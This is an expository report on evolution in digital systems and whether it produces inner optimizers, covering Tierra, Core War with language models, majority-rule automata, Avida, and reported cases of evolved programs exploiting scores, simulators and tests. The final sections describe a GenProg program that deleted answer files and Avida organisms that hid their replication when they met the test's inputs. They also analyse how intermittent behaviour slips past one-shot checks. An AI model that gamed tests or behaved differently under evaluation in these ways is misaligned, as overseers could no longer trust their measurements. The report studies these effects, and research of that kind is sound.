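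Some hosts evolved resistance. When Ray placed the 45-instruction parasite between two hosts of a 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out. Soups dominated by 79-instruction programs kept parasites out for long periods, although new ones kept appearing. Then a 51-instruction descendant of the original parasite was able to coexist with the resistant host, though fourteen other variants of the same length could not. Ray doesn't explain how the resistance worked or how this parasite got around it.

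The programs Ray called hyper-parasites use parasites to reproduce. One of them has 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. Its copy routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction code instead of returning to the caller. After every copy, that code measures the hyper-parasite again and loads its location and size into whichever processor is running. A parasite that calls the routine therefore gets one copy of itself, and from then on its processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

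Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and left soups of closely related programs. In these soups, a 61-instruction type evolved that could reproduce only next to its own kind. To return to its beginning, a program of this type jumps to a label at the end of the program before it in memory, and the processor runs past that end into the beginning of the next program. This saves labels, but a 27-instruction "cheater" can sit between the two programs and capture the processor as it passes. The sequence from the first parasites to the cheaters took about a billion instructions.

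Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray ran hosts of 20 different sizes together, and after 30 million instructions eight sizes were left. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

### Faster copying and extra processor time

Selection also improved copying. When Ray allotted turns in a way that favoured short programs, the smallest self-replicator he found had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 steps, 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor.

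A run of 15 billion instructions produced a subtler improvement. The ancestor's copy loop takes ten steps to copy each instruction, including checking whether the job is finished and jumping back to the start. A program from the end of the run copied three instructions per pass, so it checked and jumped less often and needed only six steps per instruction. Human programmers call this technique "unrolling the loop", although Ray thought no sensible programmer would arrange the code in such a jumbled way.

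The same program also got twice its share of processor time. In that run, the length of a program's turn depended on how much memory it had reserved. The program was 36 instructions long but doubled its measured size before reserving memory, so it received the turn of a 72-instruction program. Its copy loop then had to count down by two for each instruction copied, which added three steps to each pass. This is an exploit in the sense used here because reserved memory was supposed to reflect a program's length, and the program gained time by reserving twice that length.

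### What the ancestor supplied

Ray set no fitness function, but in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) he argues that the programs in effect create their own, because once parasites exist, resisting them becomes an advantage that nobody specified. He quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that such devices would not be useful for our purposes, since their criteria might diverge from ours. Ray's design still influenced which programs could succeed. His rules for allotting turns to run favoured short or long programs, and programs could borrow a neighbour's copy routine only because he let them run each other's code but not overwrite it.

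Tierra is strong evidence that exploitation can evolve without a score, given programs that already copy themselves. It can't show how copying begins, because the ancestor could already copy itself. Ray acknowledged this and compared his project to the burst of animal diversity in the Cambrian period, long after the origin of life. But he also concluded that "it is rather easy to create life", because his first program in his first language had evolved so well. That conclusion is too strong, because he had designed the language to survive mutation. He says he didn't know which of its features were essential.

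The novelty also had limits. Runs that differed only in their random numbers got stuck at different minimum lengths, such as 22, 27 or 30 instructions, and running them longer didn't help. When turns favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another million or two, and Ray never saw these populations move to a substantially different range after that. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' description of Tierra's dynamics as "limited but interesting" fits these results better than Ray's description of its evolution as open-ended.

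Ray also did not report an inner optimizer. A parasite's processor searches for a copy routine, but the operating system runs that search the same way for every program and takes the nearest match. The adaptations described above are all in inherited code.

### Core War with language models

In January 2026, Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI revived Core War as an evolution experiment. They used a language model to get around the brittleness that Ray had identified, since random mutation would mostly have produced broken code. They gave GPT-4.1 mini a short manual for the game's language and asked it to write warriors and rewrite existing ones.

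Unlike Ray, they set a fitness function. A battle between N warriors has N points available in total, and at each step the warriors still running split that step's share equally. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating others. To avoid getting stuck on one design, the search keeps the best warrior of each type, grouping them by how many processes they start and how much memory they use.

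They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. A warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% on average. But the evolved warriors were specialists, and each could beat or draw with only 27.9% of the human ones on average.

The main method, Digital Red Queen, repeats the process in rounds, and each new warrior has to fight all the earlier winners. In 96 independent series, the winners became steadily better against human-written warriors they had not met during evolution, and one evolved warrior beat about 80% of them. Fighting up to ten previous winners, instead of only the latest, also produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

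Warriors from separate series also became more alike in how they performed against each human-written opponent, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The trend is weak and appears only in statistics over many series. Unlike in Tierra, an outside program in Digital Red Queen chooses which warriors to keep and a language model writes their successors, so a warrior can win and have descendants without copying itself.

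## Automata and programs evolved to compute and learn, 1993–2020

Like Digital Red Queen, the experiments in this section used a fitness function, but they selected for abilities other than fighting. Researchers evolved cellular automata that determine whether ones or zeros are in the majority, programs that compute a logic function, and programs that follow a trail. Selection raised the scores in each case. Whether it also produced inner optimizers depends on what the evolved individuals do during their lifetimes.

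### Finding the majority

The majority task, also called density classification, uses a ring of cells that are each 0 or 1. The whole ring should turn to whichever value most cells had at the start. An ordinary program could count the cells, but a cell in an automaton can't, because it holds a single bit and reads only its near neighbours.

In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues evolved rules for this task on a ring of 149 cells, an odd number so that ties can't happen. Each cell reads seven cells, itself and three on either side. A rule is a table that gives a next state for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, too many to try. The obvious rule is for each cell to adopt the majority state of its neighbourhood. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das (1998), in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, measured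 that rule's accuracy at zero, because blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s form and neither can expand into the other.

They searched for better rules with a genetic algorithm, which breeds candidate solutions by selection, recombination and mutation. Each generation had 100 candidates, each a rule table of 128 bits. A rule's fitness was the fraction of 100 starting rows on which it reached the right answer within 298 steps, with no credit for a partly correct row. The best 20 rules passed unchanged into the next generation. To make the other 80, the algorithm took pairs of rules from the best 20, cut both at the same random point, swapped the pieces, and flipped each bit with 1.6% probability. A run lasted 100 generations.

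The starting rows used for selection covered all proportions of 1s evenly, so many of them were easy. For the final test, Crutchfield and colleagues used 10,000 rows in which each cell was 0 or 1 with equal probability. Such rows are close to evenly split and therefore hard. They also tested the rules on longer rings than those used in evolution. In 300 runs, three kinds of strategy emerged, and the accuracies below are for one typical rule of each kind:

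| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expand long blocks | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compare neighbouring regions | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule in the table turns the ring to 1s unless the starting row contains about eight adjacent 0s, which then spread to fill the ring. This works moderately well on 149 cells because long blocks of 0s are more likely when 0s are in the majority. On a ring of 999 cells, such a block will probably appear even when 1s are in the majority, and the rule does no better than guessing. Its score of about 90% during evolution came from easy rows and a fixed ring size, so it is close to an exploit of the test.

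Mitchell's group had seen a clearer exploit in earlier trials, where every rule ran for the same number of steps on the same small set of starting rows. According to *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), rules evolved that made the whole ring alternate between all 0s and all 1s, timed to show the right answer at the step when the program scored it. These rules did very poorly on other starting rows, and the researchers countered them by varying the number of steps at random.

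### How the better rules work

The same 1993 paper describes a rule that works much like the best evolved ones and is simple enough to follow by hand. Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed it to study reliable computation, not for the majority task. It amounts to two instructions:

- A 0 becomes a 1 only if the cells one and three places to its left are both 1.
- A 1 becomes a 0 only if the cells one and three places to its right are both 0.

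Here it is on a ring of nine cells with five 1s, where the last cell is next to the first:

```
step 0    1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 2    1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0
step 3    1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
step 5    1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
step 6    1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

At step 1 the fifth cell, a 1 with 0s one and three places to its right, becomes a 0. The sixth, a 0 with 1s one and three places to its left, becomes a 1. A stretch of alternating 0s and 1s then grows from this point into both blocks. By step 3 it has replaced the block of 0s, which was shorter, while part of the block of 1s remains. The 1s then fill the ring. A majority vote within each cell's seven-cell neighbourhood would never have changed the starting row.

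The best evolved rule does the same with left and right exchanged. Where 0s on the left meet 1s on the right, a stretch of alternating 0s and 1s grows by one cell per step in each direction. Where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right, the boundary stays where it is. The alternating stretch therefore reaches the far end of the shorter block first. The collision there produces a new boundary that moves back at three cells per step, overtakes the other edge of the alternating stretch, and leaves the state of the longer block behind it. Crutchfield and colleagues call these moving and stationary boundaries "particles". On a large ring, this process runs in many places at once, and the blocks that survive then meet one another over longer distances.

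The method fails in two ways. Sometimes the minority state gains too much space in the first few steps, as a random row settles into solid blocks. At other times, small blocks of the majority state are surrounded by the minority state and disappear before they can merge. In a rule from another run, the two edges of the alternating region also closed in at different speeds. One of its rings settled into a block of 85 1s and a block of 64 0s, then turned entirely to 0s.

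Two tests support the explanation in terms of particles. Crutchfield and colleagues built a model that contained only the particles' types, frequencies, speeds and collisions, and used it to predict the accuracy of the best rule and five of its ancestors. The model predicted 77.5% for the best rule, matching the measured figure, and its largest error across the six rules was 5.6 percentage points. The researchers also altered rule tables so that the alternating pattern couldn't spread. This made no difference to fitness or accuracy in an ancestor from generation 8, but cut accuracy from 59.5% to 54% in a descendant from generation 17. The pattern therefore first appeared as a harmless by-product and became useful only after other parts of the rule had changed.

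Mitchell's group had taken up the majority task to check a broader claim by Norman Packard. Packard had evolved rules for the task and reported that they clustered near the transition between orderly and chaotic behaviour. He took this as a sign that evolution favours this region when a task requires complex computation. He located the transition by the share of 1s in the rule table, and his clusters lay near 25% and 80%. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* points out that the majority task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should have roughly equal numbers of each in its table. The best rules Mitchell's group evolved did, and the group attributed Packard's result to a peculiarity of his algorithm.

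### Why no rule is perfect

Other researchers later evolved better rules. The best that Crutchfield and colleagues list reached 86.3% on 149 cells and 80.4% on 999. But in 1995 Land and Belew proved that no single rule of this kind can be right for every starting row on rings of every size. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2011), in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, give a short proof that also covers rules with random updates. For ordinary rules it goes like this:

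1. Assume that a perfect rule exists, and that on some ring it increases the number of 1s in a single step.
2. Cut that ring open and place many copies of it in a row, followed by a solid block of 0s or 1s. Choose the lengths so that 1s fall just short of a majority, and close the whole row into a larger ring.
3. In one step, every copy gains at least one 1. The only losses are at the two ends of the solid block, and they don't grow with the number of copies. With enough copies, 1s become the majority.
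4. The rule must now turn this ring to all 1s, because it is perfect and 1s are in the majority. But the ring began with a majority of 0s, so the answer is wrong.

The same argument rules out a decrease, so a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s on any but the smallest rings. It therefore could not turn a mixed ring into a uniform one, as the task requires. In the nine-cell example, the number of 1s stays at five for two steps and then has to rise.

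The proof leaves some ways around the limit. Fukś's *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* gets every case right by running one simple rule and then another, but something outside the automaton has to make the switch at the right time. According to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016), rules with random updates can make errors arbitrarily rare but can't eliminate them.

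The evolved automata are not inner optimizers, because the genetic algorithm carried out the search and the rules it produced run a fixed procedure. A ring under the Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule is an optimizing system in Flint's sense, since both uniform states recover from small disturbances, but it doesn't compare alternatives or learn from errors. If the experimenters decided that a majority of 1s should now lead to all 0s, the ring would behave as before, and only further evolution could change it. The current row is also the ring's only record of the starting row, so a disturbance that changes the majority partway through can change the answer.

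### Avida

The genetic algorithm copies the automaton rules, whereas programs in Avida copy themselves, as in Tierra. The experimenter also rewards the Avida programs for other work. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*.

An Avida program is a circular list of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Jumps go to matching patterns of instructions, as in Tierra. Each program runs on its own simulated processor. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior...* lists the processor's parts as three registers that each hold one number, two stacks for more storage, and several heads that mark where to read, write, run or jump.

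The programs live on a grid, usually 60 by 60, with one program in each cell. When a program copies itself, the system puts the offspring in a neighbouring cell and deletes whatever was there. A program therefore spreads by copying itself faster than its neighbours do. Experimenters normally start with a hand-written ancestor that can already copy itself, so these experiments don't show how often random Avida programs can copy themselves. Other researchers have counted the ones that can.

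In Avida, a program that completes a task set by the experimenter receives more processor time, so it runs more instructions per unit of time and copies itself sooner. Unlike Tierra's rules for allotting turns, these rewards let experimenters select for a particular computation. Selection can still favor behavior the experimenter did not intend, as when Avida organisms concealed their replication rate during a test.

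### The evolution of EQU

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to ask how evolution can produce a function that needs many parts working together. Programs could read in strings of 32 bits, process them, and output a result. Nine logic functions earned a reward, which multiplied the program's processor time:

| Function | Output is 1 where | Multiplier |
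|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs are equal | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions runs 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performs none. Each function counts only once in a program's lifetime, and only if all 32 bits are correct.

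The instruction set contains only one logic operation, `nand`, and programs have to build the other functions from it. EQU takes at least five `nand` operations, more than any of the others. Here is one way to do it, using four bits instead of 32:

```
X                 1100
Y                 1010
A = X nand Y      0111
B = X nand A      1011
C = Y nand A      1101
D = B nand C      0110
D nand D          1001    (1 where X and Y are equal)
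```

A program also needs instructions to fetch the inputs, move intermediate results between registers and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and couldn't copy itself.

Every population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing but provided extra material that could mutate. Copying introduced about 0.225 mutations per offspring for a 50-instruction program. Each experiment ran for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 ancestral generations.

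With all nine functions rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. With only EQU rewarded, none of 50 did, even though these populations produced more distinct programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues then ran ten populations in each of the 36 environments that can be made by removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once in each environment. Evolving EQU therefore required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

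Because Avida records every ancestor, the researchers could follow one lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared the 111th time an offspring differed from its parent. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it the same and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU was one of the most harmful, since it destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that version of the code, and the next mutation in one of them produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost that ability, so the new function depended on the mutation. They found the same kind of dependence in two more of the 23 populations.

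That first EQU program had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 with a blank destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions that the program performed. This overlap explains why the rewards for simpler functions mattered so much, because selection had already assembled and preserved most of the parts before the last mutation combined them.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps and that EQU never evolved without rewards for them. This is a fair defence of Darwin's account of complex organs, but it also means that the result depends on a reward table that people wrote, with a larger reward for each additional `nand` a function requires. The follow-up *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and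 Promotes Evolvability* (2014) used the same nine functions, but part of the selection pressure came from parasitic programs. A parasite could infect a host if it performed one of the same functions as the host, and it then took some of the host's processor time.

The EQU lineages are very well documented cases of adaptation by selection, since the researchers had the ancestors, measured the gains and traced them to particular mutations. The programs are not inner optimizers, because a program that performs EQU applies the same operations to whatever strings it reads and cannot try another function if EQU is no longer rewarded.

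### Memory and learning on a trail

Learning is worthwhile only when an individual faces conditions that its genes couldn't have prepared it for. Avida researchers approached this through navigation, first evolving programs that climbed gradients and followed trails. Grabowski (2009) then reported programs that could use past experience to guide later actions. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, describe this use of memory as genetically encoded, meaning that the genes fixed in advance how a remembered value would affect behaviour. They wanted programs that would learn for themselves what a signal meant.

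Their programs moved around a grid that contained a winding trail of nutrients. A program could sense the cell it was on, turn 45 degrees left or right, and step forwards or backwards, but only if its lineage had acquired the instructions for these actions by mutation. The ancestor had none of these instructions. It consisted of blanks and a single instruction that made the system copy the whole program, so copying was built in even more thoroughly than in the EQU experiment.

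Sensing a cell always returned 0 on a straight part of the trail and −1 off the trail. At a bend, one number meant "turn right" and another meant "turn left". The system drew both at random from 1 to 100 for each new program and kept them fixed for its lifetime, so 82 might mean left for one program and right for the next. A lineage could therefore evolve a fixed response to 0 and −1 but not to the turn signals.

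Each program was born at the start of one of four trails, chosen at random. The system scored it as follows, counting any negative result as zero:

score = (trail cells visited for the first time − visits to empty cells) / total trail cells

The score set how fast the program's offspring would run. The program itself had no access to it.

Pontes and colleagues ran 50 populations in each of four environments, which differed only in how predictable the first bends were:

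| Start of the trails | Populations that finished the trail | Finished by learning | Finished without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bend always to the right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| First bend left, second right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First two bends random, but signalled by the number of straight cells before the first | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| First two bends random, with no such signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures describe the most common program in each population at the end. A few more populations learned but never reached the end of the trail.

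Most of the programs that finished used what the researchers call error recovery. Such a program always turns the same way at a bend, say to the right. If that takes it off the trail, it steps back, turns the other way and continues. It repeats this mistake at every left-hand bend, but it can finish any trail and scores about 80%.

The learners avoided repeating the mistake. The most capable started out like the error-recovering programs, but after the first wrong turn they stored the number that had prompted it. From then on they turned the other way whenever they sensed that number, and scored 97% to 99%. Pontes and colleagues call this imprinting, because the program formed the association once and could never change it. Only two of the eleven populations in the table had a version that worked on any trail. The other nine could form the association only on trails that began like the ones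 they had evolved on.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of the two turn signals about 85% of the way along each trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn. Although their ancestors had faced only one swap per lifetime, the programs in ten of these populations could relearn any number of times and on any trail, even when the signals changed to numbers they had never encountered.

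### The order in which abilities appeared

The researchers reconstructed the ancestry of the eleven populations that had evolved learning by the end of the first experiment and of the ten that could relearn repeatedly. All 21 lineages acquired abilities in the same order: movement, sensing, navigation by reflex, and learning. Every lineage that learned from stepping off the trail had first evolved error recovery. This helps to explain why, where the first bends were unpredictable, no program got past the first bend and no population scored above 4%. The turn signals there were as reliable as in the other environments, but the lineages had no easy stretch on which to evolve the reflexes that learning builds on.

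In one lineage, the last step was a single mutation that turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81% to 98%. The mutation changed the order in which instructions ran, so that after each recovery the program stored the number it was sensing. The code for storing it had been in the lineage for many generations without affecting the score. As with the alternating pattern in the majority rules, a part with no use of its own became valuable when something else changed. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since studied this effect with associative learning in Avida, by rerunning evolution from earlier points in a lineage's history.

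Learning was still rare. Programs that finished the trail by learning evolved in about 7% of the populations in the three environments that allowed it, and relearning evolved in 2% of the populations in the second experiment. Cutting each program's memory from 26 numbers to two, the minimum for the task, made no significant difference, so lack of memory wasn't the reason. Pontes and colleagues suggest that error recovery was often good enough. A longer program takes longer to run and has more places where a mutation can do harm, so a short program that makes more mistakes can still reproduce faster.

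### Whether the learners are inner optimizers

The programs that learned meet the definition used here because they learn during their lifetimes. Their behaviour and their code both provide good evidence of this. The relearning programs changed how they responded to a signal when its meaning changed, with no change in their code. Avida programs are also short enough to read, and in the lineage just described, the researchers found the instructions that store the signal and the mutation that connected them to the rest of the program.

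The learners, however, only try one turn, then the other, and remember one result. Unlike the Sokoban network, they don't compare routes before moving, so they fall outside Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires internal search. Pontes and colleagues describe an "intrinsic value system", because the programs in effect treat an empty cell as bad and avoid whatever led to it. But they add that this evaluation is implicit in the code and not a separate module. It also differs from the experimenters' measure, the score. The programs react to −1 and have no information about their score, and the reaction raises the score only because entering an empty cell on these trails lowers it.

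The programs also differ on Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. An imprinting program adapts only to the first signals it encounters, so when the signals change it goes back to making wrong turns and recovering from them. A relearning program passes the test for any change in the turn signals, but its recovery routine is fixed, so it would probably get lost if "step back" began to move it forwards.

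Error recovery is harder to classify because it involves steering but no learning. It detects departures from the trail and corrects them. By Demski's distinction it is control, closer to a thermostat than to a planner. Inner optimizers were common in these experiments if such simple steering is enough, but rare if learning is required.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a related distinction in *Towers and Trees* (2025), building on a scheme of Daniel Dennett's. "Darwinian" creatures owe their behaviour to selection over generations, while "Skinnerian" creatures also adapt by trial and error during their lives. Godfrey-Smith adds "Humean" creatures, which learn associations without trial and error. An error-recovering program is only Darwinian, even if its path looks flexible. The learners that use their own wrong turns are both Skinnerian and Darwinian, because their ability to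 learn evolved by selection.

Selection could also remove some of that machinery. In the first experiment, where the signals never changed within a lifetime, the ancestors in some lineages could form a new association several times. Their descendants learned faster, from a single mistake, but could no longer change what they had learned.

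## How evolution exploited simulators and tests, 1994–2020

This report has already described two exploits: majority rules that showed the right answer only at the scoring step, and a Tierra program that doubled its processor time by reserving twice the memory it needed. Researchers who evolve programs, robots or simulated bodies have many similar stories, which for years they passed on mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 of them, told by the people involved. The stories fall into four groups: fitness functions that measured the wrong thing, bugs in software or hardware, solutions that were better than expected, and resemblances to biology. The first two groups consist largely of exploits.

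The exploits can also be sorted by whether the flaw was in the stated measure, the simulated physics, or the test procedure, which makes it easier to see what has to be repaired. A perfect simulator doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing, or if the score is good but individuals behave differently while the experimenter is measuring them.

### The stated measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each had a network of simple computing units that turned sensor readings into forces at its joints, and the body and the network evolved together. A typical population had 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation.

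Sims scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike motion, but early runs produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. A rigid pole that topples about its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height, so a 10-metre pole would average half a metre per second without bending a joint. Growing taller raises the score steadily, whereas walking requires several parts to work together. Sims removed the advantage by letting each body collapse and settle before measuring its speed.

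Correcting a flawed measure can introduce a new flaw. Peter Krcah, who evolved jumping creatures in a different simulator, first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but a few were towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw a long pole with heavy blocks on top kick its foot off the ground and fall head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Tracking whichever block was lowest at each moment would have prevented this, because a somersaulting body always has some part near the ground.

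Programs have passed written tests in much the same way. GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolution. It deletes, copies and rearranges pieces of the faulty program's code, and its fitness function is the number of tests that the altered program passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's repair was a program that always returned an empty list. A list is in order if no item is larger than the one after it, and an empty list has no items to violate this:

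```
input                  3 1 2
correct output         1 2 3
also "in order"        1 1 1
also "in order"        (nothing)
```

The tests didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. In *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) describes more cases from GenProg, which he helped create. One web server had a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests, since none of the five other tests used them. Adding a test for them led to a good repair. In another case, a limit on processor time was meant to catch endless loops, but GenProg produced programs that waited forever, which uses almost no processor time. Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test.

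### The simulated physics

A physics simulator calculates motion in small time steps. Sims first used the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up during fast motion. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

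A weight on a spring shows where such energy can come from. Let *x* be its position, *v* its velocity and *h* the length of a time step. The spring gives it an acceleration of −ω²*x*, where a larger ω means faster swinging. The Euler method calculates

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is ½*v*² + ½ω²*x*², and a real frictionless spring would keep it constant. Putting the new values into this formula gives

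new energy = (1 + *h*²ω²) × old energy

so every step adds energy. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once per second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings five times per second gains about 10%. Selection for speed therefore favours faster twitching, even if no creature contains anything that represents the error. The simulator that Sims described in print used a more accurate method, which shortened its steps when it estimated that errors were growing.

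Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If the corners of two body parts touched in a particular way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. The video on his web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, includes outtakes of creatures cheating in unexpected ways.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells, in a simulator that used shorter time steps for robots with more cells, which it estimated to be less stable. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their time steps were so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back up, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers stopped this by setting a larger minimum size, adding damping at the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

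In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the memory set aside for it, so the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, a force that would have destroyed both received a perfect score.

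Surprises of this sort also happen on real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two electrical signals apart, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on quirks of that one chip. When Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because they had been affecting it electromagnetically. A human designer would have tried to exclude such physical effects.

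### The test itself

In some experiments the score and the simulator were adequate, but individuals could exploit the way the test was run. One GenProg test compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and when the files were missing, the scoring code gave full marks to every program in the population. In another case, two pieces of testing software interpreted an error code differently, so programs that always crashed were recorded as passing.

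A regular pattern in a test can also make a simple individual look like a learner. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects at random in each generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answer. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and used little of their sensor input. The test always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its response after each reward. Randomizing the order solved the problem. A good score on a learning task is therefore weak evidence of an inner optimizer until someone has ruled out such shortcuts, as Pontes and colleagues did by reading the code of their Avida learners.

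### Concealed replication in Avida

The clearest case of different behaviour inside and outside a test comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. Programs there copy themselves faster if a rewarded task earns more processor time than it uses, as Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*. Ofria was studying how populations cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to measure robustness to harmful mutations without interference from new tasks that sped up copying, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving. Lehman and colleagues report what happened:

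1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others stay.
2. Replication rates held steady at first, but then began to rise.
3. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate at all, and then replicated faster than their parents in the main population.
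4. He changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those in the population. This helped, but rates continued to rise. Organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed by chance.
5. Finally, he tracked replication rates along each lineage in the running population and removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked.

Ofria gave Discover (2005) an earlier account, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. That would also have hidden their advantage, since an organism that performs no tasks gets no extra processor time. In both accounts the organisms responded to the test's inputs, but neither account includes any code or the number of populations that evolved the behaviour, so the case is much less well documented than the evolution of EQU.

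The fixed inputs in step 3 were a *test cue*, which is any difference between a test and ordinary running that an individual's behaviour can depend on. Random inputs removed that cue, but the system still judged each mutant on one short trial, so an organism could pass by performing a task only for certain inputs, such as when the first number was odd.

Suppose that a task doubles an organism's replication rate, and that the test removes any mutant that performs the task during its trial. Here is what happens to 100 mutants of each type:

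| Chance of performing the task | Mutants that pass | Average rate afterwards (parent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| ½ | 50 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | none left |

The middle figure is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. At first these mutants are worse off than ordinary organisms, because half have been deleted and the survivors are only one and a half times as fast. But the system tests only new mutants, so exact copies of a survivor are never tested. After *n* rounds of copying, the mutants' numbers relative to an equal starting group of ordinary organisms are

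½ × 1.5ⁿ

which is 0.75 after one round, 1.125 after two and about 1.7 after three. The test takes its toll once, while the faster copying pays off in every round.

Some copies will mutate again and be retested. If a share *u* of offspring are new mutants, each with a 50% risk of deletion, growth per round is 1.5 × (1 − *u*/2). These organisms outgrow the ordinary ones as long as fewer than two thirds of their offspring carry new mutations. If the task more than triples the replication rate, organisms that perform it half the time have an advantage even when every offspring is tested.

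Longer tests would help only up to a point. An organism that performs the task half the time has about a one in a thousand chance of getting through ten independent trials undetected, but one that performs it 5% of the time has a 60% chance, and afterwards it still replicates 5% faster on average. Ofria's final method avoids this problem by measuring replication in the population itself, where any real advantage has to appear.

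### Why this needs no intention

An Avida program can "play dead" during a test without representing the test, a threat or a plan to hide, although Ofria told Discover that the organisms had decided to do so when they recognized a test. Mutations produce programs whose behaviour depends on their inputs in many accidental ways. Programs that replicate quickly on all inputs fail the test, and those that replicate slowly on all inputs pass but gain nothing. A program that happens to replicate slowly on the test's inputs and quickly on others passes and then leaves more copies than its neighbours. Over many generations, such programs become common, although no individual has compared the two situations.

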